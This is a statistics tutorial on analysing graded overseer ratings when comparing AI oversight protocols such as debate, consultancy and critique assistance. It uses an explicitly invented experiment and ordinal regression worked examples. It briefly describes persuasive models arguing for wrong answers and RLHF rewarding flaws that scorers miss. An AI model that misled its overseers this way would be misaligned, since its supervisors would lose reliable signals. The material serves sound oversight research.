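# Ordinal and mixed-effects models for comparing AI oversight protocols on graded outcomes

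## Oversight experiments and the ratings they produce

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes scalable oversight as the ability to give models reliable labels, reward signals or critiques even after those models reach broadly human-level performance. The problem already affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards whatever scored well, so training can reward flaws that the scorers miss.

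Researchers have proposed several oversight protocols, which are procedures for judging an AI output. The overseer is the person or weaker AI model that judges it (many papers write judge, rater or labeler). Most experiments so far count how often overseers pick the right answer. In some, overseers give a grade on a scale such as 1 to 5, and comparing protocols then depends on a statistical model of the grades. Ordinal models treat grades as ordered categories, without assuming that the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 4 to 5. Mixed-effects models account for some overseers grading harshly and some outputs looking better than they are. Comparing protocols on graded outputs usually requires both kinds of model.

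Most of the experiments follow a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues put into practice. Researchers choose a task on which a model outperforms typical people but falls short of experts. Non-experts work with the model under some protocol, without expert help, and experts then evaluate how well the non-experts did.

### Debate, consultancy and critique assistance

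In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue against each other before an overseer. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran such sessions mainly with human debaters standing in for future AI systems. The overseer read a question about a short story that only the debaters could see, together with two possible answers, and wrote down a starting probability for each. The debaters, who each had one answer to defend, wrote their opening statements without sight of the other's. From then on the overseer, debater A and debater B took turns of up to 750 characters, and a debater could fill 250 of those with verified quotations from the story. On each turn the overseer revised the probabilities and chose whether to go on. The overseer's score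 was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* the number of times the overseer chose to continue. An extra round therefore paid off only if it brought enough information.

Other teams fix the length of the debate in advance. In the basic version in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two language models argue for three rounds and the overseer reads the finished transcript. An interactive version lets the overseer comment and ask questions after each round.

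In consultancy, a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer with no opponent while the overseer asks questions. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate, and doubled the consultant's text allowance so that a round contained as much argument as a round of debate. They assigned the consultant the right or wrong answer at random, with equal probability. This imitates a worst case of RLHF, in which a persuasive model faces a person who cannot tell true from false. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that using equal numbers of right and wrong consultants also makes an experiment equally able to detect a difference between protocols whether the consultant is right or wrong.

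Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat when a coin toss decides which answer the consultant argues for, so researchers have devised tougher ones. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would choose itself. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared this with assigned consultancy in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes double consultancy, where the overseer reads speeches from two consultants, one for each answer, who never respond to each other. Debate also shows the overseer both sides, so any advantage it has over double consultancy comes from refutation.

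Critique assistance gives the overseer a list of possible faults instead of an argument. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) showed people a passage, a question about it and a summary written to answer the question. One group also saw eight critiques from a model, with duplicates removed and the most promising listed first. This group could click a critique to copy it into their own list, edit it and add others. They marked how severe each fault was and graded the summary from 1 to 7. The other group did the same work without the model's critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used critique assistance for computer code. Reviewers opened a form that already contained the model's comments, and kept, deleted, reworded or added to them.

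More recent debate experiments borrow from this. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model, the proposer, write an answer and argue for it, while a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed. The overseer then marked the answer correct or incorrect. This is closer to ordinary use, where, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, a person typically reviews one model's answer. It also extends easily to grades, because the overseer only has to say how good one answer is.

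### From two fixed answers to grades

Most debate and consultancy experiments end in a choice between two fixed answers, one right and one wrong, largely for practical reasons. Full sandwiching requires experts to evaluate the results of every attempt. Bowman and colleagues relaxed this requirement by using multiple-choice questions with known answers, which a researcher can score without an expert present. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both took four-option reading questions and kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Having two options also gives a simple baseline, since an overseer who guesses will be right half the time.

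Recent experiments still use tasks with a known correct answer. In the human experiments of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development. Elasky and colleagues did not use a second answer, but they kept to code and logic puzzles, where a program can check the answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used mathematics for the same reason in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, although they say that protocols like debate are most needed where no such check exists, as with summaries of long documents, open-ended research and judgements that weigh one value against another.

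Such outputs are seldom simply right or wrong. McAleese and colleagues describe two critiques of the same faulty program. One correctly identifies a serious bug but adds a false claim, while the other contains no errors but raises only two quibbles. The first is arguably more useful despite its error. A right-or-wrong verdict can't capture that, so the researchers asked for ratings from 1 to 7 on several features, including how comprehensive the critique was and how helpful it was overall. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), which presents a benchmark for human and AI reasoning, criticizes multiple-choice questions in general for forcing binary scoring and ruling out partial credit, but acknowledges that open-ended answers take longer to grade and that the grading can vary.

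Even official answers can be open to dispute. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters to rate, on a five-point scale, whether the answer marked correct really was correct. The debaters rated it 3, meaning arguable, or lower in 13 per cent of cases.

When outputs can be partly correct, an overseer's verdict can't simply be checked against an answer key, so experts give each output a reference grade for comparison. If the reference grade is 2, an overseer who gives the output a 3 makes a smaller error than one who gives it a 5. The error is not necessarily a third as large, because the grades are labels for ordered categories and nobody has measured the distances between them.

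A grade also depends on the overseer's severity, which is their tendency to rate low or high whatever the quality of the output. In a two-answer experiment, an overseer who thinks poorly of both answers still has to pick one, so severity has no effect. On a 1 to 5 scale, the same overseer gives lower numbers. McAleese and colleagues avoided part of the problem by showing people four critiques side by side and using the grades only to see which critique was rated higher, reasoning that people rate more consistently within a comparison than across comparisons. Severity can also differ between protocols. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, people who had critiques available gave model-written summaries an average of 4.9, against 5.6 from those who didn't. That difference could reflect better judgment or just greater severity.

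### An invented experiment

The following experiment and its numbers are invented. Experts grade AI-written answers to open-ended questions on a scale from 1 (useless) to 5 (faultless), and a research team selects 60 of these outputs, 30 with a reference grade of 4 and 30 with a reference grade of 2. Twenty-four non-expert overseers who do not know the reference grades then rate every output once on the same scale, half of them under debate and half under consultancy. In a debate session, the model that wrote the output defends it and a second model attacks it. In a consultancy session, the first model defends the output alone. The overseer may ask questions in both, so the protocols differ only in whether there is a critic. Sixty sessions per person is a lot of work, but each participant in Bowman and colleagues' experiment worked on 100 questions.

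The team counterbalances the assignment so that overseers judge every output equally often under each protocol. It numbers the outputs so that 1 to 30 have reference grade 4 and 31 to 60 have reference grade 2, in random order within each grade. Overseers 1 to 12 judge the odd-numbered outputs under debate and the even-numbered ones under consultancy, and overseers 13 to 24 do the reverse. Each output receives 12 ratings under each protocol. Each overseer gives 30 ratings under each protocol, 15 to better outputs and 15 to worse ones. The total is 24 × 60 = 1,440 ratings, or 360 for each combination of protocol and reference grade.

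The data go into a table with one row per rating. Eight of the 1,440 rows might look like this:

| Overseer | Output | Protocol | Reference grade | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | debate | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | consultancy | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 31 | debate | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 | consultancy | 2 | 3 |
| 13 | 1 | consultancy | 4 | 3 |
| 13 | 2 | debate | 4 | 3 |
| 13 | 31 | consultancy | 2 | 2 |
| 13 | 32 | debate | 2 | 1 |

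An output has the same reference grade wherever it appears, but the protocol is a property of the individual session, so it needs its own column.

Two protocols can't be compared simply by having each overseer rate every output once under each and taking the difference, because overseers remember the first session. Someone who has watched a critic expose an error still knows about it when a consultant defends the same output the next day, so the second rating reflects both sessions. Reversing the order only changes what the overseer remembers. To prevent this, Michael and colleagues let each participant judge only one question about each story, and Carro and colleagues gave each participant a single debate. Saunders and colleagues assigned each of their conditions to a different person and reassigned the work if that person had already seen the text.

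The same language model can oversee the same output under both protocols if the experimenter starts each session with an empty context. With human overseers, different people always judge a given output under each protocol, so some of the difference between their ratings is unrelated to the protocol.

### Why the rows are not independent

Many standard tests assume that, once protocol and reference grade are accounted for, knowing one row's rating does not help predict another's. The eight rows above give reason to doubt this, because in them overseer 13 never rates an output higher than overseer 1 does under either protocol. If that pattern holds over all 60 outputs, overseer 13's ratings will tend to be low together.

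Rows that share an output are correlated in a similar way. An answer with a reference grade of 2 may be so fluent that most overseers miss its error, and most of its 24 ratings will then be too high. If ratings of the same output have a correlation of 0.2, those 24 ratings provide only as much information about outputs of that grade in general as 24 / (1 + 23 × 0.2), or about 4.3, independent ratings. Adding more overseers cannot make up for having too few outputs.

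Each overseer in the invented experiment works under both protocols, so a severe overseer lowers both averages alike, and the severity cancels when the protocols are compared. If debate changes ratings more for some overseers or outputs than for others, those differences do not cancel.

Published experiments have the same structure. Michael and colleagues drew several questions from each story, held more than one debate on some questions and had a different mix of participants in each setting. They acknowledge that their tests nevertheless assume independent debates, and they ran robustness checks for that reason.

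A few statistical terms are needed to describe a model that takes this into account:

- A **fixed effect** is a coefficient for a factor of direct interest, such as the change from consultancy to debate.
- A **random effect** is the deviation of one particular overseer or output from the average, which the model treats as a draw from a wider population of overseers or outputs.
- The **false-positive rate** is the probability that a test reports an effect where there is none, and researchers commonly set their tests to keep it at 5 per cent.
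- **Power** is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size.

Statistical power is specific to an effect and a test. Recchia and colleagues, for instance, recruited 192 participants after calculating that this would give them 85 per cent power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations when testing whether people who had consulted a model would be more accurate than the model alone.

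## Deciding whether to treat ratings as numbers or as ordered categories

The simplest way to compare debate with consultancy in the invented experiment is to average the ratings under each protocol and subtract. This approach, called interval treatment, assumes the ratings are numbers with equal steps between them. T-tests, linear regression and analysis of variance (ANOVA, which extends the t-test to more than two groups) make the same assumption. The alternative is to use only the order of the ratings.

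### What an average assumes

Suppose output A receives a 2 and a 5, and output B receives two 4s. Output B has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. If the team had labelled the top grade 7 instead of 5, the grades would keep their order, but output A would come out ahead with an average of 4.5. The comparison therefore depends on how much better a 5 is than a 4.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who sorted measurement scales into four levels in 1946, argued that researchers should use only statistics that give the same result under every acceptable numbering. For ordered categories, any numbering that preserves the order is acceptable, so his rule excludes averaging them. Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, explains the reasoning but distinguishes the rule from the assumptions of statistical tests, which rarely concern levels of measurement. Williams suggests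 researchers ask whether a test's assumptions are plausible for their data. On that view, averaging ratings is a problem if it leads to wrong conclusions.

### False alarms, missed effects and reversed effects

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, argue that treating ordinal ratings as numbers can often lead to wrong conclusions. They surveyed the articles in three psychology journals that mentioned "Likert", a term for questions answered on an ordered scale. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the ratings as numbers. *Ordinal Models* gives the number of articles as 68. The survey shows how common the practice is, but not how often it led those articles to a wrong conclusion.

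To show what can go wrong, Liddell and Kruschke assumed that each rating begins as a point on a latent scale, an unobserved continuous scale. Thresholds divide this scale into grades. A figure in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* plots the average rating against the mean and standard deviation of the latent scale, and picks out pairs of groups for which the average rating misleads:

- In a false alarm, the latent means are equal but the average ratings differ.
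- In a missed effect, the latent means differ but the average ratings are equal.
- In a reversed effect, the group with the higher latent mean has the lower average rating.

All three can happen in an oversight experiment. Suppose that judged quality follows a normal distribution on the latent scale, with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Overseers give a 1 when judged quality is below −1.5, a 2 when it is between −1.5 and −0.5, and so on up to a 5 above 1.5. The probability of a rating higher than *k* is

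P(rating > *k*) = Φ((μ − τₖ) / σ),

where μ is the latent mean, σ is the spread (the standard deviation), τₖ is the threshold between grades *k* and *k* + 1, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The average rating is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities for *k* = 1 to 4. If consultancy has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1, the average rating is 1 + 0.994 + 0.933 + 0.691 + 0.309 = 3.93.

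The table compares consultancy with three possible versions of debate, all with a spread of 2. The five grade columns give the percentage of ratings in each grade.

| Protocol | Latent mean | Spread | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 6.1 | 24.2 | 38.3 | 30.9 | 3.93 |
| Debate, no effect | 1 | 2 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 17.5 | 19.7 | 40.1 | 3.67 |
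| Debate, small effect | 1.2 | 2 | 8.9 | 10.9 | 16.6 | 19.6 | 44.0 | 3.79 |
| Debate, larger effect | 1.43 | 2 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 15.4 | 19.3 | 48.6 | 3.93 |

When debate has no effect on the latent mean, its average rating is still 0.26 lower than consultancy's, which is a false alarm. When debate has a small positive effect, its latent mean is higher than consultancy's but its average rating is lower. When the effect is larger, the average ratings are the same, so comparing them misses the effect.

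A wider spread lowers the average rating in this example because the scale stops at 5. More judgements land far from the mean in both directions, but very favourable ones are still recorded as 5, while unfavourable ones can fall to 2 or 1. The thresholds are evenly spaced, so unequal steps don't cause the drop. If the latent mean were 0, midway between the outer thresholds, the two sides would balance and the average would be 3 whatever the spread.

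Collecting more ratings makes the false alarm more likely. The invented experiment has 360 ratings under each protocol for outputs of each reference grade. With that many independent ratings, a t-test would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level more than 80 per cent of the time.

In one of Liddell and Kruschke's examples, a t-test and an ordinal model of star ratings led to opposite conclusions about which of two films people rated higher. They found the same failures in interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, which matters for oversight because a useful protocol should affect good and bad outputs differently. They also found that averaging several ordinal questions does not solve the problem. Summarizing this work in *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) give three causes: steps of unequal size, ratings that are not normally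 distributed, and latent spreads that differ between groups. They consider unequal steps the most important, although the table shows that unequal spreads can cause all three failures even when the steps are equal.

Switching to an ordinal model is not enough to fix this, because the standard version assumes that the latent spread is the same in every group. A standard model with a normal latent scale, fitted to large samples of equal size from the first two rows of the table, would also give debate a lower latent mean than consultancy. An ordinal model can avoid the error, but only if the researcher lets the spread differ between protocols.

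Unequal spreads are common in signal detection research, which studies how well people distinguish a signal from noise, much as an overseer tries to distinguish a flawed output from a sound one. *Ordinal Regression as a Model for Signal Detection* (2022) notes that the standard assumption of equal spreads is "almost always not true", because the distribution is wider when a signal is present. Debate could plausibly widen the spread too, if critics expose real errors in some sessions and talk overseers out of good answers in others.

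### The case for averaging anyway

Averages are easy to interpret because they use the units of the rating scale. Anyone who knows the scale can understand that debate lowered ratings by 0.3 of a grade, whereas a fall of 0.3 on a latent scale needs explaining. Averages are also fairly robust. Jones (2021) notes that linear regression often loses little in interpretation or fit when a scale has five or more levels, but also cites Liddell and Kruschke's work as evidence that it can fail badly. *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021) says that even quite badly misspecified models of averages seem to estimate some kind of average difference reasonably well.

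The same essay disputes the common belief that ordinal methods assume less. In the table, debate with a small effect produces more 5s than consultancy but also more 1s. To decide which protocol has the better ratings, an analyst has to decide how many extra 5s make up for an extra 1. Averaging makes that trade-off by giving equal weight to every step between adjacent ratings. If the step from 4 to 5 counted a little more than twice as much as each of the others, debate would have the higher average. An analyst who refuses to weigh the steps has to assume either that there is no trade-off or that it doesn't matter how it is made.

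Experiments can partly establish how unequal the steps between ratings are. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, tested how people use response scales and found that many use them in nearly equal steps, while extreme departures are rare. They then reproduced the results of 73 economics papers on wellbeing and checked whether renumbering the scale could change the findings. About 25 per cent of the results changed sign under some plausible renumbering, and about 60 per cent did when the only requirement was to keep the order.

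Statistically stronger results held up much better. About 95 per cent of the estimates originally significant at the 0.1 per cent level stayed significant at the 5 per cent level under any renumbering. Estimates with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 were highly vulnerable even to plausible changes in the numbering. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect.) These findings come from surveys about people's own lives and attitudes, and overseers may not use a grading scale for AI outputs in the same way. Kaiser and Lepinteur also note that very similar concerns apply to ordinal models, so their results are not simply an argument for switching to those models.

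### Robitzsch's objection to ordinal models

Robitzsch (2020), in *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables*, argues that ordinal models rely on an assumption as doubtful as the one behind treating ratings as numbers. The article is about factor analysis, which infers underlying traits from the correlations between questionnaire items. Researchers can calculate those correlations directly from the numbered ratings, or they can assume that normally distributed latent variables lie behind the ratings and estimate the correlations between those variables.

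Many articles recommend the latent variables because they perform better in simulations. Robitzsch replies that these simulations generate their data from normal latent variables, and that one could just as easily design a simulation in which the linear model is right and the ordinal model is biased. Robitzsch accepts that equal steps between categories are usually implausible, but finds steps derived from how often people choose each category just as implausible. Researchers can test whether the latent variables are normal but seldom do. Robitzsch concludes that either treatment is defensible for items with three to six categories, but does not defend treating two-category items as continuous.

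The point about simulations also applies to comparisons of oversight protocols. The table above assumes a normal latent scale and defines the better protocol as the one with the higher latent mean. A researcher who cares about the average grade itself, perhaps because a company will use it to rank outputs, has no reason to call the difference between averages of 3.79 and 3.93 a reversed effect. Researchers can't decide from the data alone whether a study should estimate the latent mean or the average grade.

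Robitzsch's objection to assuming normality applies less well to comparisons of protocols. Factor analysis needs an assumption about the joint distribution of several latent variables, whereas a comparison of protocols has one rating per row. *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) explains that a normal latent scale with freely estimated thresholds can reproduce any distribution of ratings in a single group, so normality imposes no restriction there. It does impose one when the model requires one protocol to shift every threshold by the same amount relative to the other, and researchers can check that against the ratings. Random effects for overseers and outputs usually add further normality assumptions, so the objection still partly applies to the larger models that oversight experiments need.

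### Rank tests and pass marks

Rank tests are the traditional way to compare ratings without assuming equal steps between them. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test (or Mann–Whitney test) ranks all the ratings from two groups together and tests whether one group tends to rank higher. It uses only the order of the ratings, so changing the top label from 5 to 7 doesn't affect the result.

Some rank tests, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired ratings, assume equal steps between grades because they subtract ratings before ranking the differences. If one pair of ratings goes from 2 to 4 and another from 4 to 5, the test gives the first change a higher rank because 2 is more than 1. But whether the step from 4 to 5 is smaller than the two steps from 2 to 4 can't be determined from the order of the grades alone.

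Tests that rank the original ratings can still mislead when spreads differ. If one rating is drawn at random from each of the first two rows of the table, consultancy's is higher 40 per cent of the time, debate's is higher 35 per cent of the time, and the rest are ties. With enough data, the rank-sum test would therefore give the same false alarm as the t-test. Schnuerch and colleagues argue that comparing the centres of two distributions is meaningful only if one distribution is consistently higher. In their invented example, 100 Marines and 100 students report how often they feel sad. More Marines than students answer "never", but more also answer "always". A t-test and a rank-sum test would both indicate that the students are sadder, and neither would reveal this difference at the extremes.

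Rank tests can also give circular results with three or more protocols. Suppose protocol A always gets a 3, B gets a 2 with probability 2/3 and a 5 otherwise, and C gets a 4 with probability 2/3 and a 1 otherwise. If we compare randomly drawn ratings, A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

Classic rank tests also handle only one factor at a time, as the University of Washington's *ARTool* page explains. The invented experiment has two factors, protocol and reference grade, and the same overseers and outputs recur across ratings. Running an ANOVA on the ranks inflates the false-positive rate for interactions. The aligned rank transform is meant to fix this by subtracting estimates of the other effects before ranking, but that again requires arithmetic on the original grades. Tsandilas and Casiez's *The illusory promise of the Aligned Rank Transform* cites evidence that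 the method can fail to control the false-positive rate with discrete data, such as 1 to 5 ratings.

Another option is to collapse the grades into pass and fail, which *Order Matters* describes as prevalent in applied social science. This needs no assumption about the size of the steps between grades, and it makes sense if the overseer's decision is whether to accept an output. However, the result can depend on the pass mark. In the table, if 4 counts as a pass, 69 per cent of ratings pass under consultancy and 64 per cent under debate with a small effect. If only a 5 passes, the figures are 31 and 44 per cent, and debate is ahead. Collapsing the scale also discards the partial credit that was the reason for using grades.

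Ordinal regression keeps all the categories and estimates the thresholds from the data, so the steps on the latent scale can be unequal. It can include several factors, and with random effects it can account for overseers and outputs that appear more than once in the data. It is therefore the better default for the invented experiment, provided that the researcher checks its assumptions.

### What researchers use in practice

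Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, reviewed recent practice in human–computer interaction, a field that often asks people to rate computer systems. They found 558 papers containing "questionnaire" or "Likert" in the 2024 proceedings of CHI, the field's main conference. They randomly sampled 100 of these and kept 94. The table groups the 527 statistical tests they could classify. The Kruskal–Wallis test extends the rank-sum test to more than two groups, and the Friedman test ranks the ratings within each participant or other block.

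| Method | Uses | Assumes equal steps, according to the review |
|---|---|---|
| ANOVA and related tests | 71 | yes |
| T-tests and Tukey tests | 91 | yes |
| Comparisons of averages estimated by a model | 3 | yes |
| Aligned rank transform | 93 | yes |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | 61 | yes |
| Kruskal–Wallis test | 70 | no |
| Friedman test | 56 | no |
| Wilcoxon rank-sum test | 34 | no |
| Other tests | 48 | no |

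Of the 527 tests, 319 (61 per cent) assume equal steps. The true share may be slightly lower, since the three comparisons of model estimates followed ordinal or logistic models. Nearly half of the 319 were rank-based methods, which researchers may have chosen to avoid that assumption. The most common follow-up to a Friedman test was the signed-rank test, which assumes equal steps even though the Friedman test does not. The papers used regression models only 28 times, and ten of those were cumulative-link models, the type of ordinal regression that Syiem and Velloso recommend.

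Syiem and Velloso also reanalysed data from a study that compared four ways of learning to assemble a puzzle in virtual reality. The original ANOVAs found no significant difference on any of nine workload ratings. Cumulative-link models found that one group differed from the reference group in physical demand (p = 0.019) and stress (p = 0.037). This is weak evidence that the choice of model changed the conclusion. Each ANOVA tested for any difference among the four groups, while the ordinal models compared single groups with the reference group. With three such comparisons on each of nine ratings, chance alone would produce one or two p-values below 0.05. Syiem and Velloso also compared the two models' confidence intervals for physical demand and found only minor disagreement.

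### When the choice matters most

Treating ratings as numbers is riskiest when the ratings cluster near one end of the scale and their spread differs between protocols. Both can easily happen in oversight experiments, since fluent AI outputs tend to get high grades and a protocol may make overseers disagree more. A table of how often each grade occurs under each protocol will often reveal the problem when the averages alone do not.

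The choice also matters when a conclusion depends on comparing effect sizes. With the thresholds used above and a spread of 1, raising the latent mean from 0 to 1 raises the average rating by 0.93. Raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 0.69, because more ratings are already at the top. A protocol that shifted judged quality equally for all outputs would therefore appear to have a larger effect on the weaker ones. A researcher comparing averages could mistake this for a difference in how well overseers judge good and bad outputs.

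Kaiser and Lepinteur's findings suggest that results that are only just significant need particular care. A large difference between protocols will usually have the same direction under either treatment if their ratings have similar spreads and fall mostly near the middle of the scale. Bürkner and Vuorre point out that confirming this often means fitting an ordinal model anyway, so the researcher may as well use its results.

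## Fitting a cumulative-link model

A cumulative-link model is a regression for the probability that a rating falls at or below each grade. It uses the same latent scale and thresholds as the examples above, but estimates the thresholds from the ratings instead of assuming them. A scale with five grades has four thresholds.

### From latent quality to grade probabilities

The model treats an overseer's judgement of an output as a point on the latent scale:

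judged quality = η + ε,

where η (eta) is the part that the protocol and any other predictors explain, and ε is random variation. The overseer gives a grade of *k* or lower when judged quality is at or below θₖ, the threshold between grades *k* and *k* + 1 (τₖ in the earlier example). That happens when ε is no greater than θₖ − η, so

P(rating ≤ *k*) = F(θₖ − η),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of ε. The most common choice for ε is the logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal but has heavier tails. In that case F(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The inverse of this function is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds p / (1 − p), and the model becomes

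logit P(rating ≤ *k*) = θₖ − η.

The probability of one particular grade is the difference between two neighbouring cumulative probabilities:

P(rating = *k*) = F(θₖ − η) − F(θₖ₋₁ − η).

For the lowest grade the second term is 0, and for the highest grade the first term is 1.

If protocol is the only predictor in the invented experiment, η = βx, where x is 0 for consultancy and 1 for debate. The coefficient β is how far debate moves judged quality along the latent scale. Because the equation subtracts η, a positive β shifts ratings upward. Some programs add η instead, which reverses the sign of every coefficient. Comparing the sign of β with the grade counts under each protocol will show which convention a program follows.

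The equation has no intercept, because the ratings contain no information about where zero lies on the latent scale. Adding 1 to η and to every threshold would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The size of a unit can't be estimated from the ratings either, so the model fixes the spread of ε. Christensen's *Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression with the R Package ordinal* shows that each coefficient is therefore an effect divided by the latent spread. If judgements became twice as noisy under both protocols, the same shift in judged quality would give a coefficient half as large.

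Walker and Duncan proposed the logit version in 1967, but it is usually traced to Peter McCullagh's *Regression Models for Ordinal Data* (1980), which named it the proportional odds model. A one-unit increase in a predictor multiplies the odds of a higher rating by the same factor, e^β, at every threshold, hence the name. An analyst can interpret the model this way without assuming that a latent scale really exists.

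### A case worked by hand

Suppose the team fits the model to outputs of a single reference grade and obtains thresholds of −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5 and a protocol effect of 0.8. Under consultancy η is 0, so the probability of a 1 is 1 / (1 + e²) = 0.1192. The probability of a 2 or lower is 1 / (1 + e^0.5) = 0.3775, so the probability of a 2 is 0.3775 − 0.1192 = 0.2583. Under debate η is 0.8, and subtracting it from each threshold gives −2.8, −1.3, 0.2 and 1.7. The probabilities under debate then follow from the same steps.

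| Grade | This grade or lower, consultancy | This grade or lower, debate | Exactly this grade, consultancy | Exactly this grade, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 0.378 | 0.214 | 0.258 | 0.157 |
| 3 | 0.731 | 0.550 | 0.354 | 0.336 |
| 4 | 0.924 | 0.846 | 0.193 | 0.296 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.076 | 0.154 |

Multiplying each grade by its probability and adding the results gives an average rating of 2.85 under consultancy and 3.33 under debate.

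The odds ratio is e^0.8 = 2.23. The odds of a rating of 4 or 5 rise by this factor, from 0.269 / 0.731 = 0.37 to 0.450 / 0.550 = 0.82, and so do the odds of a 5, from 0.082 to 0.183. Real ratings may not have the same odds ratio at every cutoff, so the analyst has to test for this after fitting the model.

### How the ratings determine the thresholds

With only one group of ratings, the thresholds can be calculated directly from the observed proportions. If 11.9 per cent of ratings are 1s, the first threshold is ln(0.119 / 0.881) = −2. *Ordinal Models* does this with the mood ratings of 1,160 festivalgoers on a scale from 1 to 6, using a normal latent scale. The counts, from 1 to 6, were 5, 10, 23, 151, 661 and 310. About 16 per cent gave a 4 or lower and 73 per cent a 5 or lower, which puts the last two thresholds at −0.98 and 0.62. The band for a 5 is therefore 1.6 standard deviations wide,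 while the band for a 2, between −2.63 and −2.23, is 0.4 wide.

With predictors in the model, a program estimates the thresholds and coefficients together by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed ratings most probable. In the case worked by hand, raising β from 0 to 0.8 raises the probability of a rating of 4 under debate from 0.193 to 0.296 and lowers the probability of a 2 from 0.258 to 0.157. A 4 is therefore evidence for the larger effect, and a 2 is evidence for β = 0. The program adds up the logarithms of the observed ratings' probabilities and adjusts the thresholds and β to maximise the total.

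The simplest 95 per cent confidence interval for β is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Christensen prefers profile-likelihood intervals, which need not be symmetric around the estimate. They contain the values of β that fit the data nearly as well as the estimate does when the program re-estimates the other parameters for each value.

A simpler test of whether protocol matters is Pearson's chi-squared test on the table of grades by protocol. It ignores the order of the grades, so swapping the labels 2 and 5 would not change the result. It also tests for any difference between the two distributions, which takes four degrees of freedom with two protocols and five grades, whereas the cumulative-link model tests for a single shift. *Analysis of sensory ratings data with cumulative link models* (Christensen and Brockhoff, 2013) explains how these models can give more powerful tests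 than chi-squared when the ratings are not replicated. The paper covers ratings of how much people like products, but the same reasoning applies to grades of AI outputs.

### Link functions and other ordinal models

The link is the function that connects the cumulative probabilities to θₖ − η. The main alternative to the logit is the probit, which assumes a normal latent scale with a standard deviation of 1. A probit coefficient of 0.4 means a shift of 0.4 latent standard deviations, so you can interpret it much like a standardized difference between two averages. A logit coefficient converts to an odds ratio.

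The logistic distribution has a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81, so logit coefficients are usually between 1.6 and 1.8 times as large as probit coefficients from the same data. Syiem and Velloso fitted both models to the physical-demand ratings from the virtual-reality study described above and obtained coefficients of −1.20 with the logit and −0.68 with the probit. Readers who compare coefficients from two studies need to know which link each study used.

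The choice of link rarely changes the conclusion. Converting the cumulative probabilities in the table above to a normal scale gives shifts of 0.40, 0.48, 0.49 and 0.42 at the four thresholds. A probit model would fit a single shift between 0.40 and 0.49 and reproduce the grade probabilities closely. Christensen lists three other standard links, two of them for skewed latent distributions. Later examples use the logit unless otherwise noted.

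The three common families of ordinal regression are cumulative, sequential and adjacent-category models. A sequential model estimates the probability of stopping at each stage, so it suits grades that an output reaches in stages, such as the number of checks it passes before failing one. An adjacent-category model estimates the probability of one grade against the next, such as a 3 against a 4. Both can let a predictor have a different effect at each step, but allowing this in a cumulative model can produce negative probabilities. The cumulative model is the natural choice when overseers place an output on a single scale of quality. On the festival data, *Ordinal Models* found almost no difference in predictive accuracy between cumulative and adjacent-category models with the same single predictor.

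### A minimal model formula

The R package *ordinal* can fit the model with one line of code:

```r
clm(rating ~ protocol, data = ratings, link = "logit")
```

- `clm` is the package's function for cumulative-link models.
- `rating` is the outcome. The analyst has to store it as an ordered factor, so that R treats the grades as categories in a fixed order.
- `~` separates the outcome from its predictors.
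- `protocol` is the predictor. R uses the first category in alphabetical order as the reference unless told otherwise, so the coefficient compares debate with consultancy.
- `data = ratings` names the table, which has one row per rating.
- `link = "logit"` selects the logistic latent scale.

The output has a row called `protocoldebate`, which gives β with its standard error and p-value, and a list of thresholds labelled `1|2`, `2|3` and so on. A threshold can be missing if overseers never use some grades. In one of Syiem and Velloso's analyses of an 11-point scale, the output had seven thresholds instead of ten, which they attributed to a lack of low ratings.

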